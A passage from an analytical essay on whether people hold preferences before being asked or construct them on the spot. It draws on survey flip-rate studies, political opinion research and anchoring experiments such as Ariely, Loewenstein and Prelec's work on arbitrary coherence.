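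Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, argue that people construct preferences by asking themselves a series of questions and answering from memory, and that the task determines which questions come first. Someone selling her house thinks first of its good points, while a buyer may start with the drawbacks, and whatever comes to mind first makes the rest harder to recall. Weber and Johnson also cite an experiment in which a picture of clouds on a furniture website led more shoppers to choose a comfortable couch over a cheaper one. Such an experiment could support their account, but other researchers have failed to replicate several well-known experiments with similarly subtle cues, including one that Weber and Johnson also rely on, in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age.

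### Imprecise, undiscovered and incomplete preferences

A preference can exist before the question is asked and still be too vague to answer it. Someone may be sure that she would pay £3 for a mug and that she wouldn't pay £8, but have no definite view about the prices in between. The economists David Butler and Graham Loomes studied such imprecise preferences by letting people say that they thought they preferred an option but were not sure. Standard theory doesn't allow for this imprecision. As Weber and Johnson point out, economists draw preferences as lines, which makes them infinitely precise.

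A person may have only an imprecise preference before she is asked, and construction is the process by which she gets from it to an exact answer. If she has to give a single price for the mug, an irrelevant detail could decide where in her range it falls, but she won't say £20, which is outside the range. Her answers should therefore vary within the range when the question is repeated, and rarely go outside it. The random preference model predicts the same pattern, but in that model she has an exact weight at every moment, whereas a person with an imprecise preference may not have one.

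In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. On this view, beginners choose impulsively and make mistakes, but with repetition, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect what they wanted all along. Evidence that choices become steadier with practice fits this hypothesis well. In one of Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, 84 students chose among annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and the payment for listening. The students developed stable preferences fastest if their early choices had forced them to make real trade-offs.

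However, practice could just as well have created the students' preferences as revealed them, and their steadier answers don't show which happened. A better test would be to give similar groups different kinds of practice and see whether they end up wanting the same things, as they should if the preferences already existed. Experiments on arbitrary coherence come close to such a test. In these experiments, an irrelevant number influences the first price, and later prices stay in line with it.

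Philosophers who write about incomplete preferences study a different problem. A person's preferences can remain incomplete after any amount of practice and reflection, because their goals have no common measure. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggests that people act as problem solvers because there may be nothing for them to maximize. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, argues that people often have no complete and stable ranking of what they want, and that this is rational. She adds that economists could reply that everyone has a complete ranking at the moment of choice, but that a ranking this brief explains almost nothing.

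Someone with a gap in her preferences constructs a preference only if she closes the gap by coming to favor one option. She could instead leave it open or toss a coin, so incompleteness by itself doesn't imply that people construct preferences.

### Simonson's pillow

By 2008 the constructive view was close to a consensus in consumer research. Itamar Simonson, who had discovered some of the best-known evidence for it, thought in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow* that it had gone too far. He accepted that the task and the context often influence choices. But he argued that much of the evidence reflects a narrower problem, that people are bad at judging absolute values and trade-offs and so rely on whatever comparisons are available. For example, people can easily see that one reply is shorter than another, even when they find it hard to say whether a reply that scores 6 for brevity is short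 enough.

Simonson also argues that people have inherent preferences, which he defines as stable components or dispositions present long before anything tests them. For example, he had been content with the way he slept, then tried a new kind of pillow and was surprised by how much he liked it. He suggests that this preference had been dormant all along. Similarly, people may have been disposed to enjoy the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive controller before anyone had made one.

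Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, published alongside Simonson's article, agree with much of this but would rather speak of dispositions than inherent preferences. They argue that a person has a preference only if they acknowledge it or at least act on it. Nobody preferred the Wii's controller before it existed, but many people were disposed to like lifelike games. Kivetz and colleagues think such broad dispositions are fairly stable, but that people work out how a disposition applies to a particular product when they choose. For example, someone may always have wanted a faster computer but decide in the shop whether that means a quicker processor or more cores.

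They also point out that some of the effects that supporters of the constructive view like to cite depend on preferences people already have. One is the decoy effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals makes that rival more popular. Reply C could serve as a decoy for A, since it is worse than A on both counts but shorter than B. It can make A look good only to a rater who already likes shorter and more tactful replies.

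Kivetz and colleagues describe one way to combine the two influences, which comes from a 1993 paper by Tversky and Simonson:

V(*x*, *S*) = v(*x*) + θ g(*x*, *S*)

Here v(*x*) is the value that option *x* has for a person in any context, g(*x*, *S*) is what it gains or loses from the set of options *S* around it, and θ is how much the context counts. If the rater's weight on tact is 0.55, B is worth 5.65 to her and A is worth 5.25, so she picks B when they are the only two replies. If C's presence adds more than 0.4 to A, she picks A instead. C makes no difference when θ is zero, so her preference is stable. When v is the same for every option, only the context matters. Most real choices are presumably somewhere in between, and θ could differ between people or products.

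The other replies were less sympathetic to the idea of inherent preferences, or had a different focus. *Preference construction and preference stability* calls the idea unclear and recommends studying the conditions under which preferences become stable. Dhar and Novemsky (2008), in *Beyond rationality*, focused on the content of preferences.

The objection about clarity seems right, because if liking the pillow is enough to show that Simonson already had a dormant preference for it, then every pleasant surprise is evidence of a dormant preference. Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is currently hard to test whether a choice came from a disposition or from the setting, and that something about the shop may have made the pillow attractive. A fair test would first measure the disposition, for example by recording how people sleep, and then use it to predict which pillows they will like.

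### A breakfast, a fruit and two careers

Someone who has eaten porridge every morning for years can say at once that she prefers it to toast. She remembers her preference, and if she gives a different answer on Thursday, she has probably misread the question or wants a change. The stronger claims about construction are implausible here, and psychologists who hold the constructive view don't usually make them about such familiar preferences. Still, Kivetz and colleagues warn that people who always choose in the same context may construct the same preference each time, making it look stable. If she regularly chooses toast at hotels, where someone else makes it, her choice of porridge at home may depend more on the setting than she thinks.

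Suppose a woman tries a fruit she has never seen or heard of. Before her first bite, she can't have ranked its taste against a pear's, but she may already have a relevant disposition. Kivetz and colleagues give the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate but has a disposition toward sweet foods, and so prefers it to broccoli on first tasting both. If the fruit is sweet and the woman loves sweet things, her reaction was predictable, and it would be misleading to say she made up her preference on the spot.

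Whether tasting the fruit revealed her preference or helped create it depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If she would have liked the fruit on any plate and under any name, tasting it revealed a disposition. If she liked it only because her friend called it a rare delicacy, her friend's description created at least part of the preference. Context can affect how much people enjoy an experience as well as how much they expect to, so tasting is not a neutral test either.

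Unlike with the fruit, she has too many relevant values when she chooses between two careers. Suppose she could become a lawyer or a teacher. She has cared about money, free time and being useful for years, so these values existed before she was asked. But she may have no settled view of how much free time is worth how much money. Careers are also on Slovic's list, and she might use the tactics he describes. For example, she might tell herself that teachers' pensions make up for the salary, until teaching seems better in every way that matters to her.

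Some philosophers argue that a person torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a teacher need not be indifferent between the two. If the careers were exactly tied for her, an extra £500 a year as a lawyer should make her prefer law. Many people would be just as torn as before, which suggests that their preferences are incomplete. The usual objection is that she may have a ranking but not know what it is, in which case a small raise wouldn't help her either. On that view, she still has a preference to discover, as Plott describes. But his hypothesis is very hard to test here, because she can't try both careers many times and see where her choices settle.

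## Whether changed answers alone can show that no preference existed

Someone torn between law and teaching might say law in March and teaching in April. It is tempting to conclude that she had no preference in either month. The boiler rater's two answers invite the same conclusion, and the reasoning behind it runs as follows:

1. If the rater had preferred one reply before the question, she would have given the same answer on both days.
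2. She gave different answers.
3. Therefore, she had no preference before the question.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is safe if the question was repeated without relevant changes. But the first premise assumes that any preference she had on Monday would have lasted until Thursday. If she changed her mind on Wednesday, she had a preference before each question and still gave different answers. So the argument shows at most that no single preference lasted from Monday to Thursday. The first premise also assumes that people with a preference always answer in line with it, which is false if their choices are partly a matter of chance.

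### Two raters with the same flip rate

Ruth and Joan are invented raters who both judge replies A and B. Ruth has a stable preference for A, which is worth 0.85 points more to her than B. She chooses as the random utility model describes, with *s* set to 1, so she picks A 70 percent of the time. Joan has no ranking of the two replies. Each time, she goes with the first consideration that comes to mind, such as how quickly A gets to the point or how B would keep the landlord friendly. That consideration favors A 70 percent of the time.

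Ruth and Joan each pick A with probability 0.7, so both have a flip rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 42 percent. Asking them more often doesn't help, because any sequence of answers is as likely from Ruth as from Joan. For example, the chance of A, A, B, A is about 10 percent for each. A researcher who had only their answers could never work out which of them had a preference beforehand.

A defender of the argument could weaken the first premise to say that someone with a preference would *usually* give the same answer. A flip would then be some evidence that the rater had no preference, but its strength depends on how often people with preferences flip. Suppose half the raters in a group have a preference and the other half toss a coin. If those with a preference flip 10 percent of the time, 83 percent of the raters who flip are coin-tossers. If they flip 42 percent of the time, as Ruth does, only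 54 percent are, barely more than the coin-tossers' 50 percent share of the group. The calculation also assumes that people without a preference toss coins. Joan has no preference and doesn't toss a coin, and a flip is no evidence of whether a rater is like her or like Ruth.

### Two groups with the same flip rate

Researchers more often have two answers from each of many people than many answers from one person. The average flip rate of 23 percent in Jenke and King's surveys could come from very different groups. It would occur if everyone were slightly noisy and picked their favored option with probability 0.867. It would also occur if 46 percent of people tossed a coin every time and the other 54 percent never changed their answer, because half of the coin-tossers would 
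give two different answers. The same rate could therefore reflect a public with fairly firm opinions or one in which nearly half the people have none.

Suppose also that, among people who have a leaning, half favor each option. Otherwise the first round of answers alone might distinguish the groups. For example, if everyone in the noisy group favored the same option, 87 percent would pick it, but no option could get more than about 77 percent in the mixed group.

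| Result | Noisy group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers in two rounds | 23% | 23% |
| Same answer in three rounds | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Same answer in four rounds | 56.6% | 59.8% |
| Two answers of each kind in four rounds | 7.9% | 17.3% |

Adding a third round does not help here, because the flip rate between rounds already determines how many people will give mixed answers. Three answers form three pairs. If all three answers agree, no pairs differ, and if one answer is the odd one out, exactly two pairs differ. If 23 percent of people flip between any two rounds, an average of 0.69 pairs per person differ, so half that number, or 34.5 percent of people, must have an odd one out. This is true however much people differ from each other.

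A fourth round makes it possible to distinguish the groups. The share of people who give the same answer every time differs by only about three percentage points, but coin-tossers are much more likely to give each answer twice. A couple of hundred people would usually be enough to detect that difference, provided they forgot the question between rounds.

Even then, the researcher would know only how people's choice probabilities are distributed. Someone who chooses by coin toss may have no opinion, or she may have thought hard about both options and found them equally good. Someone who picks A 87 percent of the time could be like Ruth or like Joan. And people who never change their answer may still construct it each time from the same considerations.

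### Do voters have opinions?

Political scientists have argued about unstable answers since the 1960s, because politicians can hardly follow the public's opinions if it has none. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected by chance.

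Converse reasoned that if ordinary people had meaningful beliefs that fit together in ways peculiar to each person, their answers would be fairly stable over time, but he found that they weren't. This argument resembles the one about the rater and has the same weakness. If 70 percent of people answer by coin toss and the rest never change, about 65 percent will give the same answer twice. About 65 percent will also do so if everyone has a favored side and picks it each time with probability 0.77.

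But Converse also compared how often answers changed on different questions. The same people's party loyalties were far more stable than any of their policy opinions, and their views on policies that clearly affected Black Americans were more stable than their views on foreign aid. The least stable answers were about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing, a question Converse thought many people had never considered before the interview. He also estimated, from votes in Congress, that eighteen in twenty congressmen would take the same position after two years. If answers changed only because of slips, changes should be about equally common on every question. The pattern is easier to explain if many people had no opinion about housing policy, but random utility can also explain it, because people may feel more strongly about their party.

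Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much error came from vague wording and answer categories. He applied the estimates to Converse's study and concluded that vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers. On this view, voters have stable opinions but struggle to match them to the answers the survey offers.

Researchers can separate random error from lasting changes of mind if they have three rounds of answers, because changes of mind add up over time and random error does not. Suppose the correlation between neighboring rounds is 0.45. The correlation between the first and third rounds should fall to about 0.20 (0.45 × 0.45) if opinions drift and people report them without error, but stay at 0.45 if opinions are fixed and all the variation is error. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*,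 report that studies with three and five rounds suggest almost all the instability comes from error, or at least from random variation.

Joan would pass this test too. Her chance of picking A stays at 70 percent, so her answers vary without drifting, and the statistical correction would classify her as having a fixed opinion. Zaller and Feldman similarly argue that estimates of "measurement error" are so large that researchers should explain what the error consists of, and that the term was mostly another name for unexplained variation.

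Zaller and Feldman argue that most people have conflicting considerations on most issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind, much as in Koriat's later model. They cite Vincent Sartori, who was interviewed by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild and couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee everyone an income. He thought that most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at people on welfare who refused to work. Zaller and Feldman say it would be wrong to conclude either that he had no opinion or that he had a true attitude which Hochschild failed to measure. He had values before the interview, but he hadn't given them fixed weights.

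Zaller and Feldman also show that many people who change their answers don't switch sides. In a 1980 survey, people said whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia, and about half gave a different answer six months later. But only about 13 percent moved from one side of the issue to the other. The rest moved into or out of the middle position or "unsure", as one would expect of people with mixed feelings. Looking back on his later book about public opinion, Zaller still defended its model of sampled considerations but thought he had understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to express in a survey. Someone could therefore have an opinion that matters to her and still answer a pollster's question inconsistently.

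### Averaging many answers

In 2008, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder revived the argument that measurement error explains inconsistent answers. They averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad issue and found that the averages were much more stable than the single answers. To see why, suppose that lasting differences between people and random variation contribute equally to the variance in answers to one question. The correlation between two rounds is then 0.5. Averaging four such questions cuts the random variance to a quarter, and the correlation rises to 0.8.

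The calculation works the same way whatever causes the random variation, a point Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) make against Ansolabehere and colleagues in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*. Averaging answers reduces the errors caused by vague questions, but it also reduces the variation caused by different considerations coming to mind. The higher correlation after averaging shows that the answers have something lasting in common, but that could be a general outlook from which people build their answers to particular questions.

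Freeder and colleagues reasoned that if the questions caused the instability, everyone's answers should be unstable, since everyone gets the same questions. They sorted people by whether they knew which party or candidate was further left on each issue. In an American study with interviews in 1972 and 1976, they averaged the answers to four economic questions. The correlation between the two years was 0.88 for people who had placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, and 0.36 for people who had not done so on any. Studies from other years and from Britain showed a similar gap. Using more questions made the answers of the least informed people only slightly more stable.

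The same person was also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if she knew where the parties stood on it. On most issues, however, this knowledge was linked to stable answers mainly among people who agreed with their own party. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They also cite Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi, whose models of four rounds of answers allowed for several types of respondent and favored Converse's and Zaller's explanations over measurement error.

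This is good evidence that vague questions are not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the unstable people had no opinions. Freeder and colleagues note that people who knew the parties' positions also had more extreme views. Noise causes fewer flips when someone's view is stronger, so people who didn't know the positions may have had real but weak preferences. The study also doesn't show that the stable people had answers before they were asked. Freeder and colleagues allow that some of them may make up an answer on the spot, and that the parties' positions come to mind first. They would then answer consistently for as long as they stayed loyal to a party that kept its position.

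### Jenke and King's 59 surveys

Jenke and King argue that people's choices are partly random by nature, even when their preferences are real and the questions are good. They reject both missing opinions and bad questions as the main explanation for changed answers. To test their view, they ran 59 surveys over three years, including the 53 that produced the average flip rate of 23 percent. The rate seems to have changed little since the early days of survey research. Jenke and King calculate that between 11 and 33 percent of people in a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York, changed their stated choice of candidate within a month. The range is wide because it allows for any answer the people who dropped out might have given.

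These surveys repeated the question within minutes, so they depend on people forgetting it quickly. In earlier surveys of the same type, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeat, but this is weak evidence because few people would bother to mention it. Jenke and King (2026), in their *Supplementary Appendix*, add a test with 106 people, in which those who claimed to remember the question recalled their answer no better than those who didn't. According to the appendix, the repeat usually showed the two candidates in the opposite order. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand candidate would count as changing her answer whenever the order was reversed, so some of the changed answers may come from habit rather than chance.

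Jenke and King tested whether better wording would reduce flip rates by comparing four questions from a long-running American election study with improved versions. One of the old questions asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale of defense spending, with labels only at the ends. The improved version asked whether spending should go up, go down or stay the same, and then by how much. Flip rates rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly more for the other two, and none of the differences were statistically significant. But each experiment had only 106 to 120 people and could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points, so these experiments can't show that wording makes little difference.

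Other results suggest that the question and the setting do affect how often people change their answers. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53 percent changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation with seven possible answers. People who had two seconds to choose between candidates changed their choice about half the time. With six seconds, the rate was 26 percent, and in a separate comparison it leveled off at 22 percent among people who took ten seconds or longer. Haste therefore explains some of the changes, but apparently not most of them.

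Jenke and King also tried to remove any doubt about which option was better. They told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better "for you and the country" and Candidate B a one in four chance, and then asked them to vote in four contests with the same odds. The best policy is to vote for A every time, but 45 percent of people didn't. Across eight experiments like this one, an average of 50.5 percent of people made choices that Jenke and King call stochastic, meaning partly random. Some of these experiments first quizzed people on the instructions and corrected their mistakes.

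One explanation is probability matching, a habit psychologists have observed in people and many other animals. If A has a three in four chance of being better, a person with this habit votes for A about three quarters of the time. If everyone in the experiment with four contests had picked A with probability 0.75 each time, 68 percent would have split their votes.

The 50.5 percent figure probably overstates how many people choose at random. A person who deliberately gives B one contest out of four is following a rule and might do the same next week. In two other experiments, people answered a question about a single election twice, with the candidates' odds swapped the second time. In one, the better candidate's odds were nine in ten, so probability matching would make only 18 percent of people switch between the better and the worse candidate. Yet the share choosing stochastically was at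 least 45 percent in all eight experiments. Some people may have missed the swap. Still, the results count against the first premise of the argument about the rater, because many people who had a clear reason to choose one option sometimes chose the other.

Jenke and King give another reason to think that near-indifference can't explain most flips. About 20 percent of people changed their choice even when the two candidates differed on all six listed attributes, such as party, age and education. But options can differ in every respect and still be almost equally good, as replies A and B are. A better test would use pairs of candidates in which one is better in every respect, as with replies A and C.

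Jenke and King conclude, mainly from earlier studies, that people have clear preferences on many issues. Those studies found consistent patterns in public opinion and showed how hard it is to change people's minds. These findings make it unlikely that most people answer major political questions at random, but they don't show that people have an answer before they are asked. Jenke and King themselves say that lasting dispositions and judgments formed when needed are "observationally equivalent" in this setting.

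### What the priming experiments rule out

If people change their answers because different considerations come to mind each time, then bringing the same consideration to mind before both questions should make their answers more consistent. Jenke and King tested this by asking 1,037 people to choose twice between the same candidates. Before each choice, one group read quotations from a Democrat and a Republican about the importance of young leaders and said whether they agreed. Other groups read about the personal qualities of leaders, about diversity, or about how few women hold office. A control group read none of this material.

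None of these primes changed the flip rate significantly, and a smaller experiment with a different kind of prime also found a difference close to zero. Jenke and King infer that shifting considerations are not a major cause of flips. However, the primes did affect which candidate people chose. The age prime moved the first choice by about 11 percentage points, and the prime about women moved the second choice about as much.

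A model of sampled considerations can produce both results. Suppose that everyone draws seven considerations and goes with the majority. For half the people, 70 percent of the considerations in their pool favor A, and for the other half, 70 percent favor B. Without a prime, 22 percent of people flip. If a prime always supplies one of the seven considerations, and it favors A, the flip rate falls to 13 percent among people who lean toward A and rises to 38 percent among those who lean toward B. The share choosing A goes up by 9 points, while the overall flip rate goes up from 22 to 26 percent. Jenke and King had roughly 200 people in each group, too few to reliably detect such a small increase in the flip rate.

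The primes may not have brought the same considerations to mind both times. The age prime had almost no effect on the second choice, and the prime about women had no detectable effect on the first. A prime that works on only one occasion can cause people to change their answers as well as prevent them from doing so.

The experiments make it unlikely that most flips in these surveys come from what people read just before the question. But people could still be building their answers from considerations that vary for other reasons, such as which attributes they notice first. Jenke and King used webcams to track where 609 people looked during the two questions, and people whose gaze paths differed more between the questions were more likely to change their answer. They may have chosen differently because they noticed different things, or they may already have been leaning toward a different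 candidate and looked for reasons to support that choice.

### Changing the context on purpose

A researcher could tell Ruth from Joan by changing something that neither of them would count as a reason. Suppose what comes to Joan's mind depends on what she has just read. She picks A 85 percent of the time after a run of long-winded replies and 55 percent of the time after a run of curt ones. If the two kinds of run occur equally often and at random, she still picks A 70 percent of the time overall and changes her answer 42 percent of the time. The researcher can toss a coin to decide which kind of run each rater reads before the question. Ruth's chance of picking A should stay at 70 percent, while Joan's should differ by 30 points between the two kinds of run, in the direction the researcher predicted.

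The flip rate is a much less sensitive measure. Joan's flip rate averages 37.5 percent if she reads the same kind of run before both questions and 46.5 percent if she reads opposite kinds. A researcher who looked only at flips would have to detect a difference of nine points instead of thirty.

Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War survey of this kind. Pollsters asked half of a sample of Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, and 37 percent said yes. They asked the other half first whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favored, and 73 percent then said yes to admitting communist reporters. If the two halves were alike, at least 36 percent of people would have given a different answer depending on the order of the questions. The direction of the change makes sense, because the question about American reporters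 brings fairness to mind.

A change in the amount of noise could produce the same numbers. Suppose that 73 percent of people slightly favor admitting the reporters and 27 percent are firmly against it. If the question asked alone confuses those in favor so much that they answer almost at random, about 37 percent of the whole group will say yes. If the earlier question makes the issue clearer, all 73 percent will. The example is contrived, but it shows why it would help to ask the same people several times in each context. More noise can bring the answers of someone like Ruth closer to a coin toss, but ordinary symmetric noise can't make B her more common answer. If many people's more common answer changes with the context, stable preferences with that kind of noise are no longer a good explanation.

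People might still have valued fairness all along, and the earlier question might have helped them discover that preference, as Plott would expect. If so, the two groups should give similar answers once everyone has thought about both questions.

Measuring the disposition first would also help, as with Simonson's pillow. A researcher could have the rater edit other replies and record how much she shortens them. If she has a stable preference for brevity, her editing should predict which of A and B she favors, whatever she has just read and whether the form asks for a choice or a score. A correct prediction in only one setting would be weaker evidence, because that setting could bring brevity to mind both when she edits and when she chooses.

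The simplest way to test for non-attitudes is to let people decline to choose. Jenke and King added an "I can't choose" option, which affected the flip rate, but they couldn't tell whether this was because people without a preference could now decline or because there were now three possible answers. A further survey could compare "I can't choose" with a different third option. Researchers can also show people a question again and ask why they changed their answer, as Jenke and King did in one survey. People who clicked the wrong button can say so, but those who constructed both answers when asked may easily think of a good reason for either.

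Unchanged answers are harder to interpret. The researcher may have changed something that didn't matter to these people, or changed it too little. A rater who ignores the length of the replies she has just read might still be swayed by the order in which A and B appear. One failed attempt to change people's answers is therefore little evidence of a stable preference. Answers that stay the same through many changes of context would be better evidence, especially if those changes have altered people's choices elsewhere.

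## Anchoring and arbitrary coherence

Researchers can use an irrelevant number to change the context of a question without giving people a reason to change their answer. In 1974 Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number where it stopped. Then they asked people to estimate the actual percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Psychologists call the number an anchor and its effect on estimates anchoring.

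In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that an irrelevant number, used as an anchor, could double or triple what people were willing to pay, while each person's prices for different things stayed in a sensible order. This pattern is called arbitrary coherence, because something arbitrary sets the first valuation and later ones are orderly relative to it.

### Two digits and a keyboard

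In the first experiment, 55 business students at MIT looked at six products without being told their prices: a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball, two bottles of wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, so that 34 became $34, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they wrote down the most they would pay for each one.

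Students could have to buy a product based on these answers. A random device determined whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated price would count. If the stated price counted, the experimenters drew another price at random. A student whose stated price was higher than the drawn price bought the product at the drawn price. If the stated price was lower, there was no sale.

This procedure rewards truthful answers. Suppose the keyboard is worth $30 to a student. If she writes $50 and the draw is $40, she has to pay $40 for it. If she writes $20 and the draw is $25, she misses a bargain. Writing $30 avoids both mistakes, whatever the draw. But the procedure can't elicit a true value from a student who has no exact value for the keyboard.

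Students in the lowest fifth of social security digits were willing to pay about $16 on average for the keyboard, and those in the highest fifth about $56. For the other products, the highest fifth offered 2.2 to 3.2 times as much as the lowest. The digits are unrelated to taste in keyboards, so the groups should have valued the keyboard about equally. Each fifth contained only 11 students, so the averages are rough, but the correlation between digits and price was statistically significant for every product and ranged from 0.32 to 0.52.

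Even so, over 95 percent of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball, and nearly all priced the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. The students would have seemed to know what they wanted to anyone who didn't know about the digits.

### Putting a price on an unpleasant sound

Keyboards and wine have shop prices, and a student might take any number as a hint about those prices. So Ariely and colleagues used something nobody sells, a harsh, high-pitched tone played through headphones. Participants heard a sample first, so they knew exactly what they were pricing.

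In the second experiment, 132 people, mostly MIT students, listened to the tone for 30 seconds. One group then said whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents. Another group answered the same question about 50 cents, and a third group answered no such question. Everyone then named the least they would accept to hear the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and went through the three lengths three times. On each of the nine trials, a computer drew a payment between 5 cents and a dollar. Anyone who had asked for less than the draw heard the tone and received the amount drawn, so people again did best by stating their true minimum. All three groups saw the same chart of possible payments.

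The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40 cents and the group without an anchor for 44 cents. As a result, the 50-cent group heard fewer tones than the 10-cent group and earned less, $1.53 compared with $2.16. Participants still asked for more when the tone was longer, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 and 66 cents for 60.

If people have consistent preferences that they discover through practice, as Plott proposed, the groups' prices should have moved closer together as they heard more tones. Prices fell a little after the first round, but the gap between the groups did not detectably narrow. This is only modest evidence against Plott's hypothesis, because nine trials in 25 minutes isn't much practice and participants could probably remember their earlier prices.

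Bidding against other people didn't close the gap either. In the fourth experiment, 53 students bid against each other, in groups of six to eight, for the chance to be paid for listening. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of a dollar. For the 60-second tone, bids averaged 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the dollar groups. Students could learn only from others who had seen the same anchor. Bids within each group became more alike from round to round but settled around that group's own level.

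### How the first answer shapes the next

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with an imprecise preference, in the form of a range of acceptable prices. In their example, a student with the digits 25 might pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Neither range settles whether she would pay $25, but the form requires an answer. Suppose she says yes to the ordinary wine. She then treats that answer as a precedent and reasons that if the ordinary wine is worth $25, the rare one must be worth more. She therefore accepts the rare wine at $25 too, and prices both wines above $25, with the rare one higher. Her later answers are consistent with her first, but the first could just as easily have been no.

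But consistency with the first answer doesn't explain why a high number raises prices. A student with the digits 80 who refuses to pay $80 for the keyboard can name any lower price without contradicting herself. Something must also pull her price toward $80, and Ariely and colleagues leave open what does. One theory is that people start at the anchor and adjust until they reach the nearest edge of their range. Another is that considering $80 brings to mind reasons why the keyboard might be worth that much, and she is still thinking of them when she names her own price. On that theory, the anchor works much like the clouds on the furniture website, by changing what people think of.

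The fifth experiment tested whether the first anchor matters more than later ones. Forty-four students heard three different but similarly unpleasant sounds. Before pricing each sound, they considered a hypothetical payment for hearing it again. For some students, the payments rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents, and for the others they fell from 90 to 50 to 10.

| Order of anchors | Price of first sound | Price of second sound | Price of third sound |
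|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 90 cents | 33.5 cents | 43.5 cents | 45.3 cents |
| 90, 50, 10 cents | 72.8 cents | 63.2 cents | 63.1 cents |

Both groups had just considered 50 cents when they priced the second sound, but their prices were still about 20 cents apart. By the third sound, both groups had seen all three anchors, and the students who had just considered 90 cents asked for less than those who had just considered 10 cents. The first anchor outweighed the latest, even though it had come with a different sound. If the students had treated the anchors as information, the order shouldn't have mattered. But the gap between the groups had halved since the first sound, so the later anchors probably had some effect.

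The students' yes-or-no answers also came to depend more on the amount offered. For the first sound, 55 percent would have listened again for 10 cents and 73 percent for 90 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For the third, the figures were 41 and 82 percent. Ariely and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had formed a stable minimum price during the experiment.

The third experiment shows the influence of a first price particularly clearly. Ninety students priced much longer tones, of 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Those who started with the shortest tone asked $3.78 for it and $7.15 for the longest. Those who started with the longest asked $5.16 for it and $2.01 for the shortest. Students therefore asked about two dollars more for the 600-second tone when it came last. Both groups knew that longer tones were worse, and they scaled their prices from the first one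 they gave.

### Consistent answers without a prior preference

Someone who picks her first price almost at random and then sticks to it will look just as consistent as someone who has known her price for years. This pattern, called arbitrary coherence, is a reason not to treat consistent answers as a sign that people had a preference before they were asked, as researchers often do.

Suppose that many people price a mug twice, and that their prices vary for three reasons. Differences between people that existed before anyone asked account for 40 percent of the variance, arbitrary influences on their first answers account for 50 percent, and fresh noise accounts for 10 percent. If people carry their first answers over to the second pricing, the correlation between the two prices is 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent. If they instead forgot their first answers and came under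 new arbitrary influences, the correlation would be only 0.4. If people carried over their first answers, the correlation would still be 0.9 even if no differences had existed beforehand and arbitrary influences accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

The boiler rater could be consistent for the same reason. She might pick A on Monday only because it was on the left, conclude that she likes short replies, and pick A again on Thursday. Her flip rate would be zero, even though she had no preference before Monday.

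Making people forget the question, as Jenke and King tried to do, may not solve this problem. In the fifth experiment, the first anchor affected the prices students gave for sounds they heard only later. Someone could therefore forget a particular question but keep the general idea that unpleasant sounds are worth about 60 cents. That idea may fade with time. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) found in a follow-up survey that the effect of anchors on people's estimates had faded.

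Sensible reactions to changes are also weak evidence that people had preferences before they were asked. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even shoppers who choose at random from what they can afford will buy less of something when its price rises. People also react more sensibly when they can compare. Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people what they would pay for smaller and larger quantities of goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The difference in price was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when different people priced each one and so had no earlier answer to be consistent with.

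### Tom Sawyer's poetry reading

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer gets his friends to pay for turns at whitewashing a fence by treating the chore as a privilege. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, tested whether a question could have a similar effect. They told 146 Berkeley students that Ariely, their teacher, would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. They asked half the students whether they would hypothetically pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. All the students then learned that the reading would be free. Of those asked about paying, 35 percent wanted to know where and when it would be, compared with 8 percent of those asked about being paid.

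In a second experiment, MIT students also put prices on readings of different lengths. Those who had first considered paying offered more for a longer reading, and those who had first considered being paid demanded more. The students seemed unsure whether the poetry was good or bad, even though their prices consistently rose with its length.

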